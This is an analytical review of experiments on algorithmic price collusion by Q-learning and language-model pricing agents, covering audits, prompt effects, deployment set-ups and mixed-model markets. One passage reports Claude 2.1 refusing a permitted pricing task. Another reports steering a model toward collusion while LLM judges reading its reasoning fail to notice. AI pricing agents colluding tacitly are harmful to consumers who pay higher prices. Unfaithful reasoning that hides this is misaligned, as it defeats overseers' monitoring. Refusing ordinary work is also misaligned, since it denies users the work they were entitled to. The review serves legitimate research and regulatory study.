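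### An audit of the punishment mechanism

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso asked whether trained Q-learners have a punishment strategy at all. They repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs and measured prices, rather than profits, on a scale from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The pairs averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78 in the worked example. A forced price cut set off the familiar price war, and in 98 per cent of pairs both prices then returned to their earlier levels.

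The researchers ran five checks on these agents with learning switched off:

- They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by lowering its own price, much as it did after a cut.
- They matched each agent with a grim trigger that began by charging a high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut it and so set off permanent low prices.
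- They compared each agent's reactions with the best one-period reply to its rival's last price. The correlation averaged only 0.18.
- They followed each pair from all 225 combinations of past prices. In 914 pairs every path led to the same price or cycle, so the pair would have returned there after any disturbance.
- They wrote punishment rules by hand into a table of the same size. The rules worked, so a Q-learner's table has room for them.

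Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy can sustain collusion, yet it reacts the same way whichever firm is cheaper, and two agents that use it return to the monopoly price from every starting point. So a pair of agents with a working punishment scheme could produce the results of both the forced price rise and the 225 paths. The agents had not met the grim trigger before, so their failure to cooperate with it is weak evidence of how they treat their partners.

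The results on incentives are more damaging. An agent that knew its partner's table and planned a whole series of prices could have earned 17.5 per cent more on average, although a single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the 2020 experiment. Both agents were playing best replies in only one of the 1,024 pairs, compared with half of the sessions in the 2020 experiment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation considered only single departures from the settled prices and so could miss a profitable series of them. Training may also explain part of the gap, because the audit's main runs stopped after two million periods, whether or not the agents had settled. In five pairs trained under the 2020 stopping rule, the possible improvement fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to tell how often that rule leads to an equilibrium, so it is still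 unclear how much punishment contributes to high prices within a pair.

The audit's re-matching result does not depend on that question. When agents from different runs were matched at random 2,000 times, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In the worked example, this is a fall in price from about 1.78 to 1.53, which is below the 1.70 that agents would have averaged by choosing at random from the same list. Prices fell just as far when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers conclude that collusion here is a convention specific to each pair, and that neither agent has a collusive strategy it could use with other rivals.

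### Whether more training partners would help

Training with several partners might reduce overfitting to one, but it can also lower profits. Arslan and colleagues assigned some agents to a permanent partner and moved others to a random partner after every episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. Keeping one partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27. By the end of training, this gap had grown to 0.52 among agents that could not see each other's prices. It had shrunk to 0.15 among those that could, a difference that could have been due to chance.

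A simulation that always trains the same two algorithms together may therefore overstate prices on a marketplace where sellers keep facing different rivals. It is a better model of a market where the rivals stay the same, such as two petrol stations on the same road.

It is less clear that changing partners during training prepares an agent for an unfamiliar rival. In a follow-up with plain Q-learners, Arslan and colleagues matched agents with rivals from separate runs. Profit gain fell by 0.28 for agents that had trained with a permanent partner and by 0.18 for agents that had changed partners, a difference within the range of chance. Much of the loss may occur whenever an agent meets an unfamiliar rival, however it was trained, and an agent that has trained with three partners from the same run may still have learned little about the rest of the market.

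### Firms that choose their agents with rivals in mind

The audit matched agents at random, but a real firm would choose among the policies it had trained. Luo and colleagues built a model of that choice. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and scored each of the 1,000 policies on what it earned with its training partner and on what it earned against an opponent that played the best reply to it. They then selected three groups:

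| Group | Earnings with training partner | Earnings against a best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | bottom third | middle third |
| Colluding | top third | bottom third |
| Robust colluding | top third | top third |

A firm in the model picks one of these groups and a learning rate to use after launch. It can also start with a random table, which makes ten options. The researchers drew one policy for each option and had each policy play every other for 10,000 rounds, from many random starting prices. They excluded matches between training partners. The average profits form the payoff table of a new game, in which each firm's only move is to choose an option. An equilibrium of this game is a pair of choices where neither firm can raise its profit by changing its choice alone. The researchers repeated the procedure with 40 sets of policies.

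When both firms had a cost of 1, there was one equilibrium in which both chose a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate. Their agents reached a profit gain of about 0.70 even though they had trained separately. In another equilibrium, the firms randomised among three options and reached about 0.50. Ten thousand rounds take about three months at one price every 15 minutes, which is much less time than recovery took in earlier re-matching experiments.

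When the firms had costs of 1 and 0.8, collusion did not last. The lower-cost firm mostly chose a less collusive policy that hardly adapted, because it had more to gain from undercutting. The other firm mostly chose a robust collusive policy to protect itself. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with costs even further apart, but their agents shared the same settings and had learned together.

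The figure of 0.70 also depends on the values in the agents' tables at launch. Luo and colleagues rescaled every table, and in the main game its highest value equalled what a successfully colluding agent would expect to earn. Such optimistic values keep an agent trying new prices, which helps it find a collusive one again. When firms could also choose lower starting values, both chose them in equilibrium, and collusion fell. The result for equal costs shows that separately trained agents can collude within months, but 0.70 is probably too high a forecast.

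The researchers ran a smaller version with GPT-5 mini, now an old language model, for 50 rounds with four possible prices. In both equilibria, the agents' prompts contained a record of earlier play against an opponent with which cooperation was profitable, and the agents earned close to monopoly profits. Without such a record, the model mostly charged the competitive price unless the starting prices were already collusive. The past play that a firm puts in a language model's prompt can therefore have some of the same effect as training.

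### Whether choosing the settings is already collusion

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, also treat the design of an agent as a move in a game, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two designers each choose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, with ten possible values for each. The researchers simulated all one million combinations 40 times, running each simulation for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff was the agent's average profit over the whole run, including losses from exploration.

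In the only equilibrium, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Agents with these settings try random prices more than a quarter of the time and give little weight to future profits. Their prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. To get steady high prices, at least one designer would have to keep settings that it could profit by changing. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that the real coordination happens when designers choose the settings, and that this is explicit collusion, or "orchestration", even if the agents never communicate.

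The experiment supports only part of this argument. Its designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so it does not directly show that they would reject the fading exploration used in the 2020 experiment. Firms could also end up with similar settings because they read the same textbook or hired from the same pool of specialists. Eschenbaum and colleagues likewise see coordination on design as the main danger, and note that an industry may develop a shared view of how best to build a pricing agent. In that case, a court that required contact between the firms would find none.

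In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) studied agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without seeing what their rival does. Two agents that both follow certain deterministic learning rules always end up colluding, and the researchers conclude that similarity between algorithms may make collusion more likely.

Luo and colleagues and Carissimo and colleagues disagree largely because they treat the cost of learning differently. Luo and colleagues let firms train for as long as they like at no cost, so firms can use policies that took a million rounds to learn. Carissimo and colleagues charge the firm for every bad price its agent tries, which makes long training unattractive. Offline training is cheap, so the first assumption seems closer to what a firm would do, provided its simulation resembles the market well enough for the training to be useful.

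### When each test misleads

Simulations that train agents together will usually overstate the risk of collusion if firms train their agents separately and change prices slowly. An agent that reprices once a day gets 365 rounds a year, far too few to rebuild collusion with a new rival if that takes 40,000 rounds. Joint training is also likely to overstate the risk if the firms have unequal costs and each picks the agent that suits it best.

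A test that pairs agents that did not train together and turns off their learning can understate the risk of collusion when deployed agents keep learning and reprice every few minutes. Prices may look competitive on the first day and rise over the following months. An agent that reprices every 15 minutes goes through about 35,000 rounds in its first year, so a tester could let the paired agents keep learning for that many rounds and report how prices change.

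The stranger test is also unsuitable if rivals buy their agents from the same supplier, because those agents may be copies of one another or may have trained together. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, agents that had trained together reached profit gains above 0.80 with little or no further learning. In this case the tester should use the supplier's actual agents, and self-play, in which copies of the same agent compete with one another, becomes a realistic test.

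In these experiments, even agents that did not train together mostly share an algorithm and a list of prices, and they learned in nearly the same market. Bichler and colleagues note that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing. To find out how an agent will behave among real competitors, a tester would have to include other kinds of rivals, such as simple price-matching rules and language models.

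## How language-model agents price in simulated markets

A language model can set a plausible price on its first try because its training text covers costs, customers and competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used the market from the 2020 Q-learning experiment to test whether such models would also charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude.

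### How a language model becomes a pricing agent

A language model only turns one text into another, so a firm needs a small program around it. In each period, the program that Fish and colleagues wrote sends the model a prompt with five parts:

- an instruction to maximise the firm's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and a price above which no customer will buy
- a record of the last 100 periods, with both firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profits
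- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote in the previous period
- a form with spaces for its observations, new plans, new insights and a price

The program reads the price from the form, charges it, and saves the new notes for the next period. If the answer does not fit the form, the program queries the model again, up to ten times. The model does not change during the simulation and retains nothing between periods, so past periods can affect its prices only through the record and the notes. The prompt does not give the demand formula, reveal that the rival is also a language model, or mention retaliation or price wars.

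The paper reprints the prompt that one agent received in its tenth period. The agent had opened at 1.50 while its rival charged 3.75, and both then tried a range of prices. Both charged 1.85 in the eighth period and 1.80 in the ninth. The ninth-period price gives a profit gain of 0.90, so the agents had come close to monopoly profits, although their prices were still falling. The agent's notes recommended staying 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival, but in the ninth period it undercut the rival's previous price by only 0.05.

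### What changes without training

The Q-learners of 2020 needed about 1.5 million rounds to settle. A run with language models lasts 300 periods, which is ten months at one price a day or about three days at one every 15 minutes. A firm can therefore use a language model in a real market immediately, and the agent has no training partner to overfit to. A tester can run the same model the firm will use, for as many periods as it will face in its first months.

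Other parts of the forecast are harder with language models. A Q-learner's strategy is a table, so Calvano and colleagues could compute the best reply to it. A language model's price may depend on anything in 100 periods of history and two files of notes, which allow too many situations to list. The model also picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different prices and a tester needs many runs. The forecast applies only to one version of the model with one prompt, and the firm or its supplier can change either overnight.

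### A check with a single firm

Fish and colleagues first let each of five models set prices without a competitor, in three runs of 300 periods. If a model cannot find the most profitable price on its own, a firm has little reason to use it, and any high prices the model sets in a duopoly may be mistakes.

Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs. After the first 100 periods, it earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum profit in nearly every period. Claude Instant settled on wrong prices, and GPT-3.5 settled in only one run, also on a wrong price. Llama 2 could not fill in the form. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case writing that it was uncomfortable giving advice that might take advantage of consumers.

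In a further test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every period.

### Two prompts, two price levels

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed under one of two prompts, which I call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both included instructions to put long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the undercutting prompt instead added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

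The researchers ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. With the profit prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices were above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.689 and each firm earned 28.62, a profit gain of about 0.55.

When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The undercutting prompt therefore did not lower prices by teaching the model something new. It seems to have changed what the model focused on.

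Fish and colleagues also rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory should weaken collusion. The average price hardly moved, at 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. The unchanged price is less surprising given that the prompt did not say how impatient to be. Even a very impatient firm could keep its price at 1.70 in this market, because a discount factor of 0.17 is enough to sustain that shared price.

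Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bid won. In theory, both should bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when it stressed that higher bids win more often. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports different outcomes for simulations run in English and Portuguese.

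### Newer models in the same experiment

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4. The average price was 1.79, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43, and the median profit was 29.19. Two firms that steadily charged 1.79 would each have earned about 32.5, so prices must have been unequal or unstable in at least some runs.

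*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the comparison of the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 had failed the single-firm check, so one update by the supplier made the model usable as a pricing agent.

The profit prompt again led to higher prices and profits than the undercutting prompt, but both were lower than with GPT-4. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive one. A forecast based on GPT-4 would have correctly predicted which prompt leads to higher prices, but wrongly predicted prices above the competitive level with the undercutting prompt.

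### Whether fear of a price war keeps prices high

Researchers can study the agents' motives through their notes, which they cannot do with tables of Q-values. Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They classified 221 of these as being about avoiding a price war, using a measure of similarity in meaning. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60 per cent of them.

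An agent's notes may not influence its price, so the researchers tested whether they do. They reset each run to an early period, between the second and the thirteenth, and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. They then compared the price the agent set with the price from the original run.

Prices rose by 0.039 on average. They rose by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt but only by 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt, perhaps because those agents were already cautious. Erasing the insights cannot explain the whole effect, because the researchers also erased them when they inserted plans to undercut the rival, and prices then fell by 0.038.

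This is good evidence that the notes affect prices and that worry about price wars raises them. But the effect is small. Agents with the undercutting prompt ended up charging about 0.22 above the competitive price, and a single inserted sentence moved their early prices by about a quarter of that.

It is less clear that the agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, a cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the agent in the next period, compared with about 0.002 with the undercutting prompt. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, since the agents follow each other's prices up and down and the reaction fades gradually.

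A reaction this weak would not deter a firm that knew about it from cutting its price. The estimates for the profit prompt imply that a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lead the rival to lower its own price by about 0.02. Suppose both firms charge 1.85 and each earns 33.35. If one permanently cuts its price to 1.75 and the other gradually lowers its price to 1.83, the first then earns about 35.8 per period.

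The estimates are averages over price changes that the agents chose themselves, so a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response. Forcing a price cut, as in the 2020 experiment, would show whether it does. Until then, it seems more likely that the agents keep prices high because they expect a price war, whether or not their rival would start one. A competitor that tried a lower price might earn more profit.

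### Telling a model not to collude

If a sentence in the prompt can raise prices, a firm might hope to lower them with a different one. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this with a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The researchers left out the notes and began each run with a made-up round near the competitive price. They ran each prompt 20 times for 300 periods and averaged over all 300. The paper argues that AI reasoning agents should pass a behavioural test before they set prices.

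| Instruction | Average price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 43.5 | 27.36 | 0.442 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.782 | 41.5 | 29.47 | 0.611 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 34.8 | 24.44 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a warning about penalties | 1.957 | 33.8 | 24.71 | 0.211 |
| Maximise sales | 1.839 | 35.9 | 22.66 | 0.032 |
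| Minimise the market price | 1.318 | 48.2 | 15.01 | −0.636 |

When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900 while profits fell. When they told the agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, the profit gain fell to 0.278, but results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. In another variant, a separate copy of the model acted as a "warden" that could fine the firms, and the profit gain was 0.393.

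The paper concludes that reasoning models have an inherent bias towards collusion that largely overrides firms' instructions. A simpler explanation, that this model is bad at setting prices, fits the results at least as well. When told to maximise sales, it sold less than when told to maximise profit. In a market without competitors, it earned only 72 per cent of the highest possible profit, whereas GPT-4 had earned nearly all of it in the check by Fish and colleagues. If the model cannot raise its own sales when told to, it may also not know how to avoid collusion.

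The paper's results with GPT-5.4, a newer and much stronger model, support this explanation. By default, the model's profit gain was 0.202 and its average price was 1.554. With the instruction to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.474 and the profit gain to 0.000, almost exactly the competitive outcome. Adding a definition of a cartel or a warning about penalties to the prompt did not change the result. So a prompt can work with one model and backfire with another, and a firm would have to test it on the model it plans to use.

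### Why price and profit must both be reported

The profit gain alone would suggest that the small model obeyed, although customers faced higher prices.

The average price alone is misleading too. Two firms that steadily charged 1.900 would each earn about 33.7, almost the full monopoly profit. These agents earned 24.44, so their prices must have varied widely. If both firms charged 1.50 in half of the periods and 2.30 in the other half, the average price would be 1.90, but each firm would earn only about 23.9, a profit gain of 0.14. Price swings like these look more like confusion than coordination.

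Sales figures help to show how customers fared. Dividing profit by sales gives the average margin per unit sold, and adding the unit cost of 1 gives the average price paid. That price was about 1.63 under the default prompt and 1.70 under the instruction to avoid collusion. This rise of about 4 per cent is much smaller than the rise in listed prices, because customers bought less when prices were high. But sales also fell by a fifth, and the customers who went without were worse off too. A useful test report therefore includes prices, profits, sales and the variation in prices within each run.

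### Written reasoning as evidence

A language model's written reasoning might reveal collusion that prices alone cannot prove, but asking the model about its intentions is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* tested whether a model's pricing could change without a visible change in its reasoning. The researchers replayed ten runs from every period to see which steps had led to higher or lower profit gains later on. They picked the 50 steps that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most, and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers that its network computes as it writes, during the reasoning at each step. The average difference between the two groups gives a direction $v$. While the model was writing its reasoning and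 its price, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations $h$ at one layer of the network:

$$h' = h + m\,v$$

A positive $m$ pushes the model towards collusion and a negative one towards competition. Other language models then judged the reasoning. The table shows results for two of the judges. One gave the probability that the agent was colluding, and the other scored the likelihood from 1 to 10.

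| $m$ | Average price | Profit gain | DeepSeek judge: probability of "yes" | Llama judge: score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.013 | 32% | 7.6 |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34% | 6.2 |
| 50 | 1.766 | 0.781 | 34% | 3.2 |

The profit gain rose from 0.013 to 0.781, but the DeepSeek judge's ratings barely differed. Across seven judges, neither kind of rating had a statistically significant link with $m$. The paper concludes that the reasoning was never a reliable sign of what drives the prices.

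The Llama judge's scores complicate this conclusion because they fell steadily as the agents became more collusive. The reasoning therefore probably did change, but this judge scored the change in the wrong direction. An authority that relied on its scores would have investigated the most competitive agents first. A better judge might find signs of collusion in the same text. Judges can also detect open collusion. When the prompt told the agents to collude, the DeepSeek judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

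The experiment also altered the model's internal workings, which an ordinary firm would not do. It shows that a model's prices can be inconsistent with its reasoning, but not how often this happens in an unaltered model.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine unaltered models and distinguished two senses in which reasoning can be faithful. Structural faithfulness means that the influences a model describes match those that show up in its prices. Intent faithfulness means that a model that writes about competing or cooperating prices accordingly.

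The structural faithfulness score, used for markets with three sellers, compares two lists of links between agents and their rivals. The first list links each agent to the rivals it mentioned in its reasoning. The second links each agent to the rivals whose past prices helped to predict its next price, beyond what its own past prices could predict. The score is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either.

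Across the eight models in these runs, there was no clear relation between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and its profit gain, so honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. GPT-5 had the highest structural score for faithfulness, 0.594, but still reached a profit gain of 0.271. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit gain, 0.359, and a structural score of 0.406.

The models ranked differently on intent. In runs with two sellers, the Claude models' words matched their prices most closely. They wrote about cooperating when they priced cooperatively, so a reader could have spotted it. However, the measure is crude. It counts a price as cooperative if it is above the rival's last price, competitive if below, and neutral if about equal, so two sellers that both charge the monopoly price every month would count as neutral.

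The profit gains in the two-seller runs are less reliable than those in the three-seller runs because Lee and Park used the wrong competitive profit for two sellers. On the scale of the worked example, they used 18.3 instead of 22.3. One of the resulting averages is above 1, which is impossible for a true profit gain. The intent scores do not depend on the competitive profit.

An agent's reasoning trace might not help a court even if it clearly states an intent to cooperate, because the law allows an agent to plan to match its competitor's price. The T-Mobile email in the text-message case likewise described lawful conduct. The trace would be more useful to the firm, which could read it before launch and change the prompt.

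### What a test establishes about a model

Researchers control every condition in these simulations, so they can tell what caused a difference in prices. If two sets of runs differ only in one sentence of the prompt, and prices differ by more than would be expected by chance, that sentence caused the difference. A firm can use such tests before launch to find out whether its agent tends to overcharge and to compare prompts.

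A difference between two prompts found with one model does not always appear with another. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt with both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with GPT-4 this also held when demand varied at random. But when Lee and Park reminded their agents that a lower price may attract customers, the effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's profit gain with three sellers rose from 0.016 to 0.354, but this may also be chance because there were only three runs per prompt.

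A low price can also have more than one cause. Several of the small open models in that study earned less than they would have at the competitive price, and Llama 3.1 often set prices below the cost of production. The published prompts do not include the unit cost, which may be part of the reason. A regulator that looked only for high prices would approve these models, even though a firm that used them would lose money.

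All these pricing experiments also take their basic demand figures from the 2020 study, and most have copies of one model compete. Testing ten more models under the same conditions would add evidence about models but hardly any about markets. The small DeepSeek model's profit gain of 0.442 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.136, which reflects only how much the 20 runs differed. It excludes the error from using the wrong demand formula or the wrong rivals, which more runs would not reduce.

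## How rivals and deployment set-up change what language models do

Self-play is the usual test because a firm always has access to its own agent but seldom to its rivals'. But competing firms may buy pricing software from different suppliers, give it different instructions and feed it different data. If prices depend on these differences, a simulated market of identical agents may poorly predict what happens in the market the agent will enter.

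### Changing one seller at a time

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) began with two identical sellers in the market of the worked example, then made them differ in one respect at a time. The sellers ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each seller's prompt contained its cost, up to 100 periods of history, its last plan and a discount factor (0.95 for a patient agent, 0 for a short-sighted one). Each market ran ten times. A run stopped once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

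| Sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 2% |
| One patient, one trained Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |
| One large model (32 billion parameters), one small (14 billion) | 1.78 | 21% |
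| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51* | 3% |

*Prices never settled, so the figure is the lowest price in the final period. The average price was probably higher.

Keppo and colleagues expected the result on data from theory. A seller that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. If the rival notices a cut with probability $\rho$, the grim trigger holds only when

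$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi}{\pi^D-\pi+\rho\,(\pi-\pi^N)}.$$

Sustaining a shared price of 1.70 requires a discount factor of at least 0.17 if the rival notices every price cut, and at least 0.68 if it notices one in ten. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could keep that price even if they noticed only one cut in 50. Demand in this market has no random element, so the seller without price data could have detected a cut from its own sales. Collusion is therefore possible in theory, and the low price probably reflects what the agents paid attention to. In the run that the paper describes, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60 while the other tried lower prices and settled at 1.55.

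The figures for three or more sellers need correcting, because Keppo and colleagues compared those sellers' prices with the competitive price for two. Each extra seller lowers the competitive price, to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Prices were 46, 23 and at least 15 per cent above these levels. Four sellers overcharged about as much as two, and three charged 2.00, the monopoly price in a market of three. Five sellers overcharged less, but their prices were not close to competitive.

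Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the two-seller markets five times each with GPT-5 mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one could not see its rival's prices. The researchers interpret these falls as the same weakening of collusion, but all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925. Two firms that both charge 2.31 have a profit gain of 0.14, while two that both charge 2.00 have a profit gain of 0.96, which is close to full monopoly profits. The difference between the agents therefore lowered the price for customers but increased the sellers' profits.

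Two short-sighted GPT-5 mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. An agent maximizing only today's profit would have charged much more, so the model seems to have treated short-sightedness as an instruction to undercut.

### Four sellers, four providers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave every seller the same instructions and data but varied the model. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model, all with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. Lee tested eleven line-ups of models, running each 20 times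 for 200 periods and averaging the last 50. A run counted as settled if at most five of those 50 periods included a price change by any seller.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
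| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had the lowest profits and the highest prices. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, and the sellers kept adjusting to one another without settling. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

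Opening prices explain much of the remaining difference in prices. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Both models lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. The prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5, so 2.50 was the midpoint. A different upper limit might therefore have changed Claude's opening price and perhaps its final price, but Lee did not vary the limit.

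The average profit gain was 0.31 in markets that mixed models and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, well above the 0.48 predicted by averaging their separate markets, while one seller of each model reached 0.02, well below the predicted 0.40. Lee attributes the high figure to Gemini's high opening price. This is plausible but not yet established, because the high figure was not significant after correction for the seven comparisons. Only the result for one seller of each model remained significant, and on only one of two tests.

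### Why the seller that leads on price earns less

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By undercutting the Gemini sellers, which kept prices up, the DeepSeek sellers achieved a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller of each, although Claude's average there was slightly above DeepSeek's.

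The two-seller example shows why a firm might accept the smaller share. Suppose firm A keeps its price at 1.65. Firm B's most profitable reply is 1.55, which earns B 30.0 and leaves A with 23.7. A earns less than B but more than the 22.3 each would earn under competition.

A could now cut its price to 1.51 and earn 25.6 for one period. B's best reply would then be about 1.49, A would have to cut again, and both would soon be back at 1.473. If A cares about later periods, it does better to stay at 1.65 and let B undercut it. Neither firm threatens the other, and B needs no patience because it takes the highest profit available today.

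Against a rival that always makes its most profitable immediate reply, A does best by holding its price at about 1.65. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent averaged 1.653 while its short-sighted rival charged 1.60. Most of the 10 per cent overcharge in that market may therefore persist without punishment. Lee's leaders did not retaliate much either. Once the market had settled, a Gemini seller lowered its price only 22 per cent of the time in the period after a rival undercut it.

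This kind of leadership works because B's best price rises when A's does. It works badly where firms choose quantities, because if A produces less to raise the price, B's best reply is to produce more, which partly offsets A's cut. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models restricted output and kept prices high in a quantity-setting market with several unequal firms. Prices returned to the competitive level once the few largest firms used programs that made the best reply to recent market results. The incentive to produce more when a rival cuts output may explain why replacing only some of the sellers was enough to restore competition.

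### What standard learners do in a harsher market

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and customers buy 1,000 units each period, paying at most 0.36 per unit. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the sales. Most agents could choose from 21 prices, and with those prices two sellers are in competitive equilibrium when both charge 0.10, 0.113 or 0.126.

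To test ordinary algorithms there, the researchers paired seven standard learners with one another and with themselves, making 28 markets, and ran each market for ten million periods with ten random seeds. The final price was competitive in 25 markets. The clearest exception was UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours prices it has tried less often. Two UCB agents ended at 0.343, close to the monopoly price. The seven learners did not include the Q-learner from the 2020 experiment.

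Pairs of learners that could calculate what each price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took 600,000 periods, or about 17 years if they set a price every 15 minutes. A forecast based on the slower learners' eventual behavior would therefore be of little use for predicting a firm's first years with them.

### The same model with different inputs

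Bichler and colleagues then tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two kinds of deployment set-up, meaning everything around a model that shapes its prices. The raw-history agent worked much like the agents of Fish and colleagues. It set a price every period and saw both firms' prices from the last 100 periods. The summary agent saw a table of how each of its own prices had performed, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned a probability to each of the 21 prices, and a program drew prices at random from this distribution until the next update.

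The raw-history and summary agents used the same model. In self-play, raw-history agents ended with an average market price of 0.322 and took 85 per cent of the gains from trade. Summary agents ended at 0.113 and left 95 per cent of the gains to customers.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers returned to the market in the worked example and changed the raw-history agent piece by piece, running each version five times.

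| Set-up of both sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Raw-history agent | 1.91 |
| Chooses from a list of 21 prices | 1.95 |
| Issues a distribution over those prices | 1.94 |
| Cannot see its rival's prices | 1.73 |
| Sees summaries instead of raw history | 1.71 |
| Sees summaries and no rival prices | 1.61 |
| The same, and issues a distribution | 1.59 |
| The same, and updates every 50 periods | 1.53 |

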